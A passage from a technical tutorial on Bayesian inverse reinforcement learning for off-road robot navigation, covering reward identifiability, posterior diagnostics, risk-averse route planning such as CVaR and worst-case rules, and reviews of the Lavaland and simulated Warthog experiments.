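A few demonstrations of route B would put an upper bound on the gap. If the driver took route A 26 times and route B 4 times, the best-fitting gap would be 0.94 with a standard error of 0.27.

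### Features that always occur together

Suppose the map also has a "rough" feature, and every grassy cell at the training site is rough while every asphalt cell is smooth. Route B's 2 grass cells are then also rough, so its reward is 4w_A + 2(w_G + w_R). Raising the grass weight by 1 and lowering the roughness weight by 1 doesn't change the reward of any route at this site, so we can learn only the sum w_G + w_R from the drives.

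Suppose the asphalt weight is fixed at 0 and many drives with a realistic number of crossings have shown that the grass and roughness weights sum to −1. Four pairs of grass and roughness weights on the grid fit: (−2, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −2). With a uniform prior they are equally probable, so the grass and roughness marginals each give the four values a probability of ¼. Both marginals look like that of unseen mud, although the posterior fixes the value of rough grass at −1. The values of smooth grass and rough asphalt, which the robot may meet at the next site, remain as uncertain as they were under the prior.

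Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a test of this kind with two sensor indicators that always matched during training. In the test map, one sensor classified some cells as grass while the other classified them as the goal. A planner that maximized the reward as written drove to those cells, because the reward happened to put its weight on the sensor that classified them as the goal. Their method allowed for the possibility that the reward depended on either sensor, and went to a goal that both sensors classified as one.

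Three or more features can also be inseparable. If every grass and gravel cell at the site has a puddle, and no other cell does, the puddle count always equals the grass count plus the gravel count. No two of these features always occur together, so an engineer who compares the maps only in pairs would miss the problem.

### Shifts and rescalings

Because routes A and B are equally long, the drives reveal only the difference between the asphalt and grass weights. Adding the same amount to both weights doesn't change which route is better at the training site, but it can at other sites. For example, the drives along route A fit asphalt and grass weights of (0, −1) and (−1, −2) equally well. At a site where the road crosses 12 cells of asphalt and a shortcut crosses 2 of asphalt and 4 of grass, the road is better by 4 under the first set of weights, but the shortcut is better by 2 under the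 second.

Rescaling is different because the scale of the weights can be inferred from random errors. If β is known and a driver crosses grass on 12% of drives, we can infer a reward gap of 1. A driver who never errs would act the same if all the weights were ten times as large, so the scale stays unknown. Skalse and colleagues find the same contrast when a person compares pairs of routes. The comparisons show how much better one route is if the person makes errors of the assumed kind, but only which route is better if the person makes none.

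If β is unknown, the demonstrations again cannot determine the scale of the weights. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses the same trade-off to normalise its features, since dividing them all by R and multiplying the inverse temperature (the counterpart of β) by R gives an equivalent model. An engineer who tests the method in simulation has to allow for shifts and rescalings of the weights, because otherwise a correct result could look like a large error. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore removes both from the recovered weights before comparing them with the true ones.

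### Diagnosing the posterior

The simplest diagnostic is the normalised entropy of each weight's marginal, which Ellis and colleagues use to flag uncertain terrain. Their printed formula divides the entropy by log₂|R| = 6, where |R| = 64 is the number of weight vectors. A marginal over four values has at most 2 bits of entropy, so this formula can't give more than 0.33, and a threshold near 1 would never flag any terrain. They report 0.981 for mud, which requires dividing by log₂ 4 = 2. Their average mud weight of −0.687 confirms this. If that average comes entirely from the prior's lower probability for a mud weight of 1, dividing by 2 gives a normalised entropy of 0.981.

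Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, but not how much the drives contributed to it. With the Laplace prior from earlier, unseen mud has an entropy of 0.84 before and after any number of drives. This is close to the 0.78 for grass after three drives with a uniform prior. Comparing the posterior with the prior distinguishes the two cases, usually through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(w | D) log₂(P(w | D)/P(w)). The divergence is 0 bits for mud under either prior and 0.44 bits for grass.

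Both measures can mislead when the weights are correlated, because each describes only one weight at a time. The table shows both measures for the cases above, with a uniform prior.

| Weight | Normalised entropy | Change from prior (bits) | What the drives determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, absent from the site | 1.00 | 0 | Nothing |
| Grass, 30 drives along route A | 0.47 | 1.07 | Grass is worse, by an unknown amount |
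| Grass, 26 drives along A and 4 along B | 0.79 | 0.41 | Grass is worse by 1 |
| Grass, always rough, with the sum fixed | 1.00 | 0 | The value of rough grass |

The drives with four crossings give the most precise information about grass relative to asphalt. They put a probability of 99% on a gap of 1, and the entropy of the gap, normalised over its seven possible values, is only 0.02. Yet the grass marginal is more spread out than after thirty identical drives. Three pairs of asphalt and grass weights have that gap, (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −2), so the grass weight could be 0, −1 or −2. The marginals are even less helpful for rough grass. Taken separately, they allow any value from −4 to 2 for a cell whose value the drives have fixed at −1.

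We can find these combinations automatically by computing the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. An eigenvector is a direction in which the matrix only scales vectors, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the feature counts in that direction. In the original example, λ is 2 for asphalt against grass (1, −1, 0), and 0 for both asphalt and grass together (1, 1, 0) and mud (0, 0, 1).

A small eigenvalue λ can leave a direction almost as undetermined as a zero eigenvalue would. The drives supply information of about nβ²λ in that direction, and the prior supplies 1 divided by its variance. The uniform prior on four values has a variance of 1.25, so it supplies 0.8. If nβ²λ is much less than 0.8, the posterior in that direction mostly reflects the prior. This comparison treats both distributions as roughly Gaussian, so for avoided features the engineer should also check whether the marginal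 is concentrated at the end of its range.

The covariance test depends on the list of available routes, so if that list wrongly omits every grassy route, grass will look like an unseen feature. The features' units also affect the eigenvalues. A slope measured in degrees has a much larger variance than the same slope in radians, so the features need comparable scales or priors that reflect their units.

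### What more sites and more drivers add

Log-likelihoods from different sites add, as do their curvatures, so a direction stays flat only if it is flat at every site. Routes A and B differ by (2, −2, 0) in their feature counts, and the road and shortcut between the gate and the shed differ by (6, −4, 0). Neither pair alone determines both the asphalt and grass weights, but the two pairs together do, because (6, −4) is not a multiple of (2, −2).

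However, the two differences are similar enough to leave one direction poorly determined. With one drive at each site and equally likely routes, the eigenvalues for asphalt and grass are 14.9 and 0.067. Both weights rise together along the weak direction, and about 12 drives at each site are needed for the evidence in that direction to match the prior. Cao and colleagues warn of the same problem for general rewards. Recovering a reward from two environments means solving a system of linear equations, and if that system is nearly singular, small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the reward.

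Their general result explains why one site is not enough when every move in every cell can have its own reward. With 100 cells and 4 moves, there are 400 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the moves in each cell add up to 1, so perfect knowledge of the driver's policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, and 100 remain free. Cao and colleagues show that these are the values of the cells, meaning the total reward the driver expects from each cell onwards. For any choice of values v, the reward

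r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes the observed policy π optimal, where λ is the strength of the driver's randomness and s′ is the next cell. A program can't tell whether the driver enters a cell for its own sake or for what comes after it.

A second environment with the same reward gives a second equation for each r(s, a). *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a computable test. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation per cell and move, 400 in all, for 200 unknown cell values. The test computes the rank of the coefficient matrix, which is the number of independent columns. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank is 199, one less than the number of unknowns. In a grid of this size, two drivers whose moves went astray with probabilities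 of 0.4 and 0.2 passed the test, and so did two who faced the same risk but discounted later rewards differently.

The rank is very sensitive to errors in the estimated effects of the moves, since a little noise can make dependent columns look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a safety margin that grows with the size of those errors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the test can fail. If a change in the cell values at one site alters the reward in exactly the same way as a different change at the second site, we can't tell from the two sites whether the reward contains that alteration.

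For learning terrain weights, adding another driver at the same site is less useful than adding another site. A second driver helps average out individual habits but has the same routes to choose from, so the flat directions stay the same. For example, if none of those routes crosses mud, demonstrations from another driver add no information about the weight on mud.

Some rewards can't be learned from demonstrations, however many sites and drivers there are. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that can depend in any way on a variable nobody controls, such as the weather. A driver can't steer out of the rain, so we can't tell from the drives how much the driver dislikes rain itself, though we may be able to tell whether rain makes grass worse than asphalt. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a related distinction between representational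 ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, and experimental ambiguity, which the right choice of environments can remove. If the demonstrations include no mud, the ambiguity about its weight is experimental. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that letting the person work alongside the robot and correct it doesn't remove the ambiguity if they only ever share one environment.

A linear reward makes all this easier because it has few unknowns. An example from Rolland and colleagues suggests that using features can change the problem significantly, although Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features does not. The example is a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, each of which includes a productivity level that the firm can't control. Observing two firms gave a matrix of rank 552, but recovering an unrestricted reward requires a rank of 799. When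 the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known features, the test succeeded and the weights could be recovered exactly. The gain depends on having the right features, and it doesn't extend to a feature that is absent from every site.

A robot also doesn't need to recover the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for whether every reward that fits the observed drivers leads to the best policy in a new environment. In a grid with wind, no number of drivers could identify the reward, but after four drivers under different wind patterns, the recovered reward gave the best policy under a new pattern. For terrain weights, the corresponding test checks whether each difference in feature counts between routes at the new site is a weighted sum of the differences at the training sites. If so, none of the flat directions affects the robot's choice there. After drives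 along route A, a new site with asphalt, grass and routes of equal length passes the test. The site with a 12-cell road fails, as does any site where some routes cross more mud than others.

A passing result still depends on the assumption that a terrain is worth the same everywhere. Skalse and colleagues let the reward vary with the cell a move happens to lead to, and show that a reward that fits the old site perfectly can then take any value wherever moves have different effects at the new site. Terrain weights prevent this by giving every grass cell the same worth, which is safe only if the classifier's "grass" covers the same kind of ground at both sites.

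## Planning a route when the weights are uncertain

A posterior gives each route a range of possible rewards, but the robot must pick one route. Suppose it reaches a fork at a new site. One branch crosses three cells of mud, the other three cells of grass, and the branches are otherwise the same. After three drives along route A, the mud weight is still equally likely to be −2, −1, 0 or 1. The grass weight has a mean of −1.31, with about half its probability at −2. The robot's choice of branch depends on its planning rule, even with the same posterior.

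### Planning with the mean weights

The most direct rule is to maximise expected reward. A route's feature counts φ(ξ) don't depend on the weights, so

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ).

The route with the highest expected reward is therefore the best route under the mean weights, so the planner needs only one costmap. At the fork, the expected reward is 3 × (−0.50) = −1.5 for the mud and 3 × (−1.31) = −3.9 for the grass, so the robot takes the mud.

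Ramachandran and Amir prove the same result for policies. The value of policy π from state s is V^π(s, R) = x(s, π)·R, where x(s, π) lists the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. This is linear in R, so averaging over the posterior replaces R with its mean. The loss from following π is V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R), where V* is the value of the best policy for R. V* does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected loss. They state the theorem for every norm that combines the losses from different starting states, but their proof covers only the sum. If the combined loss is the largest of the separate losses, for example, its expected value also depends on which losses occur together under the same rewards. With a single starting cell, there is only one loss and the theorem holds.

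Planning with the posterior mean ignores how spread out the posterior is. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, plan with the mean after combining reward functions that a designer wrote for several environments, and they acknowledge that this ignores uncertainty about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the effect on a small grid where the robot knows the reward of every tile except one, whose prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. Under the posterior mean, the shortcut through the unknown tile has a value of 8.0 and the route around it has a value of 5.2. When they plan with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the robot goes around.

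If the prior expresses what the engineer believes about mud, and the reward scale reflects how bad it is to lose the robot, no rule does better on average than planning with the mean weights. More cautious rules are useful when one of these conditions fails, as it does when the grid of weights stops at −2 but the mud might trap the robot for good.

### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and look for a route that does well under the worst of them. They describe two versions:

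whole route: maximise min_w w·φ(ξ)

cell by cell: maximise Σ_s min_w w·φ(s)

The first version applies one weight vector to the entire route, and the second can apply a different one to each cell. Suppose the set has two vectors, both with asphalt at −1. One puts grass at −2 and mud at 0, and the other reverses those two values. A route over two cells of grass and two of mud scores −4 under either vector, so its whole-route minimum is −4. Its cell-by-cell minimum is −8, because every cell counts as −2. If the alternative is five cells of asphalt, which score −5, a planner using the whole-route minimum chooses the grass and mud, while one using the cell-by-cell minimum chooses the asphalt. The cell-by-cell rule guards against grass and mud both being bad, a case that neither vector describes.

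The cell-by-cell rule is also easier to compute, because it gives each cell one number that an ordinary search such as A* can use. The whole-route minimum doesn't split into a sum over cells, so the planner has to solve a linear programme, which maximises a linear objective under linear constraints.

Both versions depend on how many vectors the program draws. If mud has a 1% chance of being disastrous, a set of 10 vectors includes one in which it is about 10% of the time, and a set of 100 does so 63% of the time. The number of vectors therefore affects how cautious the planner is, as well as how much computation it needs. The whole-route version needs more vectors because a single vector has to contain every hazard. With three unseen terrains whose weights are independently uniform over four values, a set of 10 vectors has only a 15% chance of including one with all three weights at their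 lowest value. The chance that each weight takes its lowest value in at least one of the 10 vectors, not necessarily the same one, is 84%.

### The Lavaland study

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but she writes a reward function for a training map that has no lava. Their method, inverse reward design, treats this function (the proxy) as evidence about what she wants. It computes a posterior over the true weights from the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training map. That behaviour gives no evidence about the lava weight, which therefore stays uncertain.

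The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, with layouts generated so that neighbouring cells tended to match. The metric was the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the two simpler conditions, the robot had features that identified the terrain, and the program picked the proxy weights at random. One condition tested the robot on lava, which it had not seen in training. The other used two sensors that agreed in training but later disagreed about lava.

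The two harder conditions had no lava feature. Instead, each cell produced 50 noisy measurements whose distribution depended on its terrain. The designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one condition, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of these three known terrains turned the values into weights on the raw measurements. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the weights applied to those labels.

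A robot that followed the proxy literally often drove into lava, while one that combined the posterior with worst-case planning mostly avoided it. Results with raw measurements were similar to those in the simpler conditions. Every method did worse with the classifier because it had no label for lava and sometimes labelled a lava cell as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner by comparing several versions on the two simpler tasks before the main experiment. Taking the minimum cell by cell was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole route, and this choice made more difference than anything else they varied. They suspect the sampling problem described above is the reason. The results on the simpler tasks are probably inflated, because the planner was chosen for doing well on them. They also counted only entries into lava, not the length of detours, and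 the unseen terrain was always harmful, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly.

### Measuring reward from a reference point

Worst-case planning can also prevent the demonstrations from having any effect on the route. In the running example, after three drives along route A, asphalt has a 2.3% chance of being worth −2, so a set of 100 weight vectors includes that value about 90% of the time. The set will almost certainly include −2 for grass and mud as well. The cell-by-cell minimum then gives all three terrains a weight of −2, and the robot takes the shortest route regardless of terrain.

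The cause is that the drives reveal only differences between routes, so the planner should compare each route with some reference. With a reference whose feature counts are φ_ref, the whole-route rule becomes

maximise min_w [w·φ(ξ) − w·φ_ref].

Subtracting a reference does not change the plan under the mean weights, because it lowers every route's expected reward by the same amount. But it can reverse a worst-case plan. If the reference at the fork is the grass branch, grass scores 0 under all weights and mud scores 3(w_M − w_G), which is −9 in the worst case, so the robot takes the grass. If the reference is the mud branch, mud scores 0 and grass scores −9 in the worst case, so the robot takes the mud. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, the reference option wins unless another option beats it under every weight vector in the set.

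They compared three references:

- **The initial state.** Its reward counts as zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The average feature counts from training.** The robot tends to repeat the mix of terrain it would have crossed on the training map.
- **The logarithm of Z(w).** Subtracting log Z(w) from a route's reward gives its log-probability under the maximum entropy model, so the robot looks for a route that would be a fairly likely choice under every set of weights.

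Using the training counts as the reference worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, so that a route much like the training routes was usually still available. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. For the three drives along route A, the training reference is pure asphalt. Relative to that reference, each asphalt cell scores 0 and each grass or mud cell scores −3 at worst, so the robot again stays on the road. But this reference doesn't help at the fork, because the two branches have the same score.

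### Averaging over the worst cases

The single worst vector may be very improbable. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages the reward over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a definition that also works for a finite set of weight vectors:

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / q },

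where X is the uncertain reward and q is the worst fraction. (They write q as 1 − α.) For example, suppose a cell of mud is worth −10 with probability 0.1 and its other possible values start at −2. For the worst 25% of cases, the best σ is −2, which gives −2 − (0.1 × 8)/0.25 = −5.2. The direct average is the same: (0.1 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−2))/0.25 = −5.2.

An older measure, value at risk, is the reward at the edge of the worst fraction, so it doesn't reflect how much worse the rewards beyond that edge are. If the mud had a 4% chance of being worth −10, its value at risk for the worst 5% would still be −2. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently.

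Pure CVaR planning ignores average performance, so Brown and colleagues combine the two:

maximise λ × mean reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

At λ = 1 this is planning with the mean, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases count. Brown and colleagues turn the problem into a linear programme whose unknowns are σ and the expected number of visits to each combination of cell and action. The constraints require that the robot leaves each cell as often as it enters or starts there, after discounting. A policy's reward under any weight vector is then a weighted sum of the visit counts, which keeps the problem linear. They report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends this objective to continuous movements and to environments with unknown dynamics, where the linear programme can't be used.

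The solution may involve random choices. In one example, a factory has to decide when to replace machine parts, and neglecting them usually costs little but occasionally a great deal. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything, while with λ = 0 it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Mixing reduces the risk across many machines, but a robot at a fork takes only one branch each time, even though its score in the formula is the average of the two. An engineer who wants protection on every trip should restrict the planner to fixed routes.

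*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead applies a risk measure such as CVaR at every step of the value calculation. This resembles the cell-by-cell minimum, since the bad case can differ from step to step. The two approaches agree on a route whose only uncertain terrain is mud, because one weight covers all the muddy cells. They differ when a route crosses several uncertain terrains that are unlikely to be bad together.

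### Comparing with the demonstrator or with the best route

CVaR also needs a reference point, and Brown and colleagues tested two choices on a grid with red and white cells. The single demonstration kept to white cells and ended at an exit, but it didn't show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst 5% of cases. With plain reward and λ = 0, the robot took a shortcut through a red cell because some sampled reward functions penalized white cells too. When they subtracted the demonstration's reward, which amounts to using the training feature counts as the reference, the robot avoided red completely at λ = 0 and took more shortcuts as λ increased.

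Brown and colleagues also compared their policies with two earlier methods, one that plans for the worst case and one based on maximum entropy. Both try to match the demonstrator's feature counts, which made them choose many moves at random and sometimes delay reaching the exit. The new policies did better across the posterior, both on average and in the worst cases. But the linear programme maximises those quantities, so the comparison doesn't show which policy a person would have preferred.

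Regret compares a route with the best one available under the same weights:

regret(ξ, w) = max over ξ′ of w·φ(ξ′) − w·φ(ξ).

Adding the same amount to the features of every route doesn't change regret, so regret needs no separate reference point. Regret is also unaffected by uncertainty that can't change the choice, such as the value of a muddy stretch that every route has to cross. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* aims for a policy whose regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The disadvantage is computing time, because the planner has to find the best route for every weight vector in the set before it can compare candidates. The full grid in the example takes 64 searches.

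Minimising regret, which is how much worse the chosen branch is than the better one, leads the robot to take the mud at the fork. In the worst 10% of cases, regret averages 9 for grass and 4.6 for mud. Grass scores worse because the mud might turn out to be good ground, and regret counts missed opportunities in the same way as damage. Regret alone is therefore not enough for engineers who mainly want to avoid losing the robot.

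### One fixed weight for each uncertain terrain

Ellis and colleagues choose the weights before the robot leaves. If the normalised entropy of a terrain's weight is at least 1 − ε, their rule gives that terrain the lowest weight on the grid. Otherwise the terrain gets its mean weight. This produces one set of weights and one fixed costmap, so planning takes no longer than usual and an engineer can inspect the weights in advance. They contrast this with inverse reward design, which they describe as planning with several reward functions while the robot operates. But when each cell has exactly one terrain label, a program can also compute the cell-by-cell minimum in advance, as one number per terrain.

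At the fork, mud has an entropy of 1.00, so it gets a weight of −2, and its three cells total −6. Grass has an entropy of 0.78 and keeps its mean weight, for a total of −3.9, so the robot takes the grass.

The rule can change a terrain's weight abruptly near the threshold. Ellis and colleagues used ε = 0.01, so mud's entropy of 0.981 under their uniform prior fell just short of the threshold and mud kept its mean weight. They note that ε = 0.05 would have lowered the weights of both mud and grass to −2. The planner would then have treated the two terrains as equally bad, although the driver had avoided only one.

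The rule can also give a wrong value because it treats each weight separately. In the rough-grass example, both weights have an entropy of 1, so the rule gives each −2. A cell of rough grass then gets −4, although the drives had fixed its value at −1.

### Turning rewards into costs

Shortest-path searches need costs that are never negative. The usual solution is to subtract each cell's reward from a constant C that is at least as large as the highest weight:

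cost(s) = C − w·φ(s).

The constant C also affects the plan, even for a robot that uses mean weights. Each cell adds C to the route's total, so a larger C penalises long routes more. The table shows how far the robot will drive on asphalt to avoid three cells of mud, using the mean weights after three drives (0.31 for asphalt and −0.50 for mud).

| C | Cost of an asphalt cell | Cost of three mud cells | Longest asphalt detour |
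|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0 | 2.43 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.50 | 6 cells |
| 2 | 1.69 | 7.50 | 4 cells |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that shifting every cell's features by the same amount leaves a mean-reward plan unchanged, which is true in their setting because every route has the same number of steps. The same shift can change the plan for a robot that stops when it reaches its goal. The drives along route A can't determine C, because routes A and B are equally long. An engineer can choose C so that the penalty for crossing a cell of asphalt reflects the time or energy required, or record drives in which the person had to choose between a short rough route and a long smooth one.

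### Why CVaR does not avoid the mud

The table applies the rules to the three cells at the fork. The variance rule, from *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), subtracts the variance of a cell's reward from its mean. In the last column, the engineer has moved 10% of mud's prior probability to a new value of −10 and left the rest evenly spread.

| Rule | Grass | Mud, uniform prior | Mud, 10% at −10 |
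|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.9 | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| Mean minus variance | −5.9 | −5.3 | −32.1 |
| CVaR, worst half | −6.0 | −4.5 | −9.8 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −6.0 | −6.0 | −30.0 |
| Threshold, ε = 0.01 | −3.9 | −6.0 | −4.4 |
| Threshold, ε = 0.05 | −3.9 | −6.0 | −30.0 |

With the uniform prior, only the threshold rule prefers grass. CVaR can't prefer it, whatever fraction of cases it averages, as the cumulative probabilities show:

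| Probability that the weight is at most | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Grass | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 |

For any level of badness, grass is at least as likely as mud to be that bad or worse, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. The worst 10% of cases for mud are therefore no worse than the worst 10% for grass. The same holds for any other fraction, so CVaR never ranks mud below grass, though it can rank them equally.

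The same thing happens whenever mud and grass start with the same independent prior, because the drives lower only the grass weight. A rule that prefers grass here goes beyond risk aversion and against the posterior. The threshold rule does this because it ignores the chance that mud is good. The variance rule would also prefer grass if the planner multiplied the variance by more than about 1.35, because variance penalises outcomes that are better than expected as much as those that are worse.

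Overriding the posterior can be reasonable, since the uniform prior from −2 to 1 is a placeholder and few engineers would risk a vehicle on what it implies about unfamiliar mud. Another option is to change the prior. With 10% of the probability at −10, mud's mean weight is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.45, which is slightly worse than grass, so even the mean rule chooses grass. The mean rule does so only when −10 has at least 8.5% of the probability, whereas CVaR for the worst 10% chooses grass when −10 has any probability above zero.

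After this change, the threshold rule can make the robot less careful about mud, even though the change tells the program that mud might be disastrous. Mud's distribution is now slightly less even, so its normalised entropy over the five values falls to 0.977. With ε = 0.01, the rule no longer treats mud as uncertain and raises its weight from −2 to −1.45.

The change in the prior also has to reflect a real difference between the terrains, so the engineer has to know that mud might trap the vehicle and grass won't. If grass gets the same 10% probability at −10, the three drives raise that probability to 25%, because the driver would be very likely to avoid grass if its weight were that low. The mean grass weight then falls to −3.45, and the robot chooses the mud again.

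### The cost of too much caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar ground that is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. At a site where the only dry road is gravel, and the drives included no gravel, a robot following the threshold rule would cross wet grass instead. Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They argue that the right degree of caution depends on the task, since a car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner need not avoid an unfamiliar floor pattern.

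Liampas measured this loss of reward on simulated 12 × 12 grids where the true reward was known. While the weights were still uncertain, which is when caution is meant to help, the cautious planners earned much less reward than the mean planner, and in some cases the robot stayed near its starting point instead of going to a goal. The difference disappeared once the program had learned the reward. Of the four settings he tried, subtracting the variance once gave the best compromise between reward and certainty. Subtracting it 100 times, or taking the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards in each cell, did less well.

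On 100 random grids, Bajgar and colleagues found a smaller loss in performance, measured on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal. For each of three methods of computing the posterior, they compared a plan for the mean reward with a plan for the worst 10% of cases. The table's last two columns show worst-case performance under ValueWalk's posterior.

| Posterior | True reward, mean plan | True reward, CVaR plan | Worst 10%, mean plan | Worst 10%, CVaR plan |
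|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk's accurate posterior, cautious planning did not reduce the true reward, but its gain in the worst cases was within the margin of error. With AVRIL's posterior, caution prevented much of the damage from the poor estimates. The policy that was best under the true reward scored only −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases because it crossed cells that the demonstrations had left uncertain, so a cautious planner would have rejected it. Each cell in these grids had its own random reward, so good surprises could offset a few bad ones. An error in a shared mud weight instead adds up over every muddy cell on the route.

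An engineer can reduce over-caution by choosing λ based on the detours it produces, which are easier to judge than λ itself. If mud's weight has a 10% probability of being −10 and CVaR is taken over the worst 10% of cases, the robot will cross up to 3 cells of grass to avoid 3 cells of mud at λ = 1, up to 10 at λ = 0.5 and up to 14 at λ = 0.

The robot can also ask a person about unfamiliar terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be essential, and Liampas tested them by introducing new features in six batches of simulated maps, with two questions per batch. The program reached optimal performance after about 40 updates to its posterior, compared with at most 30 when it had all the features from the start. Until then, the cautious planner avoided the most uncertain routes, and its reward had about half the variance of the mean planner's. However, the simulated person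 who answered the questions knew the true reward, and a real operator may have to guess how bad the mud is.

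## What the robot experiments show

The main test of the method described so far was in simulation. Experiments on real vehicles have tested parts of the method, such as learning terrain weights from a few drives or planning with uncertain costs.

### The simulated village

Ellis and colleagues simulated a Clearpath Warthog, a large wheeled robot with LiDAR, motion sensors and two cameras, in a village with asphalt, grass, mud, buildings, trees and vehicles. A person drove the robot by remote control through a part of the village without mud and stayed almost entirely on the asphalt. Ellis and colleagues don't report the number of drives, so the experiment doesn't show how few drives are enough.

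The researchers trained three models on the same drives: a Bayesian model with the uniform prior that excludes equal weights, a Bayesian model with a Dirichlet prior, and a maximum entropy model. For the Bayesian models, they used the grid of 64 weight vectors with values from −2 to 1. They set β to 0.3 to express low confidence in the driver, and ε to 0.01.

The simulator supplied the correct terrain label for every pixel, and the robot mapped the area before it planned a route. Ellis and colleagues did this so that perception and mapping errors would not obscure the effect of the weights. The table gives the normalised entropies and the weights the robot used.

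| Model | Entropy, grass | Entropy, mud | Asphalt weight | Grass weight | Mud weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.974 | 0.981 | 1.000 | −0.258 | −0.687 |
| Dirichlet prior | 0.759 | 0.797 | 1.000 | −0.687 | −1.253 |
| Maximum entropy | – | – | 0.567 | −0.304 | 0.000 |

Asphalt's entropy was below 10⁻¹³ in both Bayesian models. The robot then drove three test scenarios five times with each model, always from the same start to the same goal. The runs differed because the mapping was imperfect.

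| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route in mud, uniform prior | 20.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of route in mud, Dirichlet prior | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of route in mud, maximum entropy | 31.2% | 17.2% | 89.9% |
| Path length, uniform prior | 335.8 | 436.0 | 454.6 |
| Path length, Dirichlet prior | 343.4 | 431.0 | 492.6 |
| Path length, maximum entropy | 327.0 | 267.2 | 465.0 |

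The extra driving needed to avoid mud varied widely. In scenario 2, the robot with the uniform prior drove 436.0 units instead of 267.2, a route 63% longer. It avoided about 46 units of mud (calculated by multiplying the share in mud by the path length), so it drove 3.7 extra units for each unit of mud avoided. That detour is worthwhile if the mud would trap the robot, but not if it would only slow it down. In scenario 3, the same model avoided about 418 units of mud on a slightly shorter route. Both Bayesian models still entered the mud in scenario 1, but the Dirichlet model crossed only about 21 units of it, compared with 102 for maximum entropy.

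Ellis and colleagues compared the Dirichlet model with maximum entropy using two-tailed tests. The differences in mud were significant in all three scenarios (p = 0.00000003, 0.0004 and 0.0000001). The difference in path length was significant in scenario 2 (p = 0.00001) but not in scenarios 1 and 3 (p = 0.25 and 0.23). With five runs per model, the nonsignificant results are weak evidence that the lengths are equal, and in scenario 3 the Dirichlet route was on average 6% longer.

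The small p-values show that the results are repeatable in these three scenarios, but not how often the method would work at a new site. The five runs of each scenario share the same map, start, goal and training drives, so any estimate for new sites would rest on three scenarios in one village.

### Why the threshold rule never applied

The threshold rule lowers a terrain's weight only if its normalised entropy is at least 1 − ε, which was 0.99 here. No terrain reached that value in either model, so the robot used the posterior mean of every weight and the experiment didn't test the rule. Ellis and colleagues write that both models rank mud last because of its high uncertainty, but the rule didn't lower mud's weight in either model.

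A different ε would have activated the rule, but only a narrow range would have applied it to mud alone. With the uniform prior, ε must be between 0.019 and 0.026. Below that range the rule does nothing, and above it the rule also lowers grass to −2. With the Dirichlet prior, the range is 0.203 to 0.241, so no single value of ε works for both models.

If the rule didn't lower the mud weight, something else must have. A short calculation from the published numbers reproduces the figures for the uniform prior, though Ellis and colleagues don't report this calculation.

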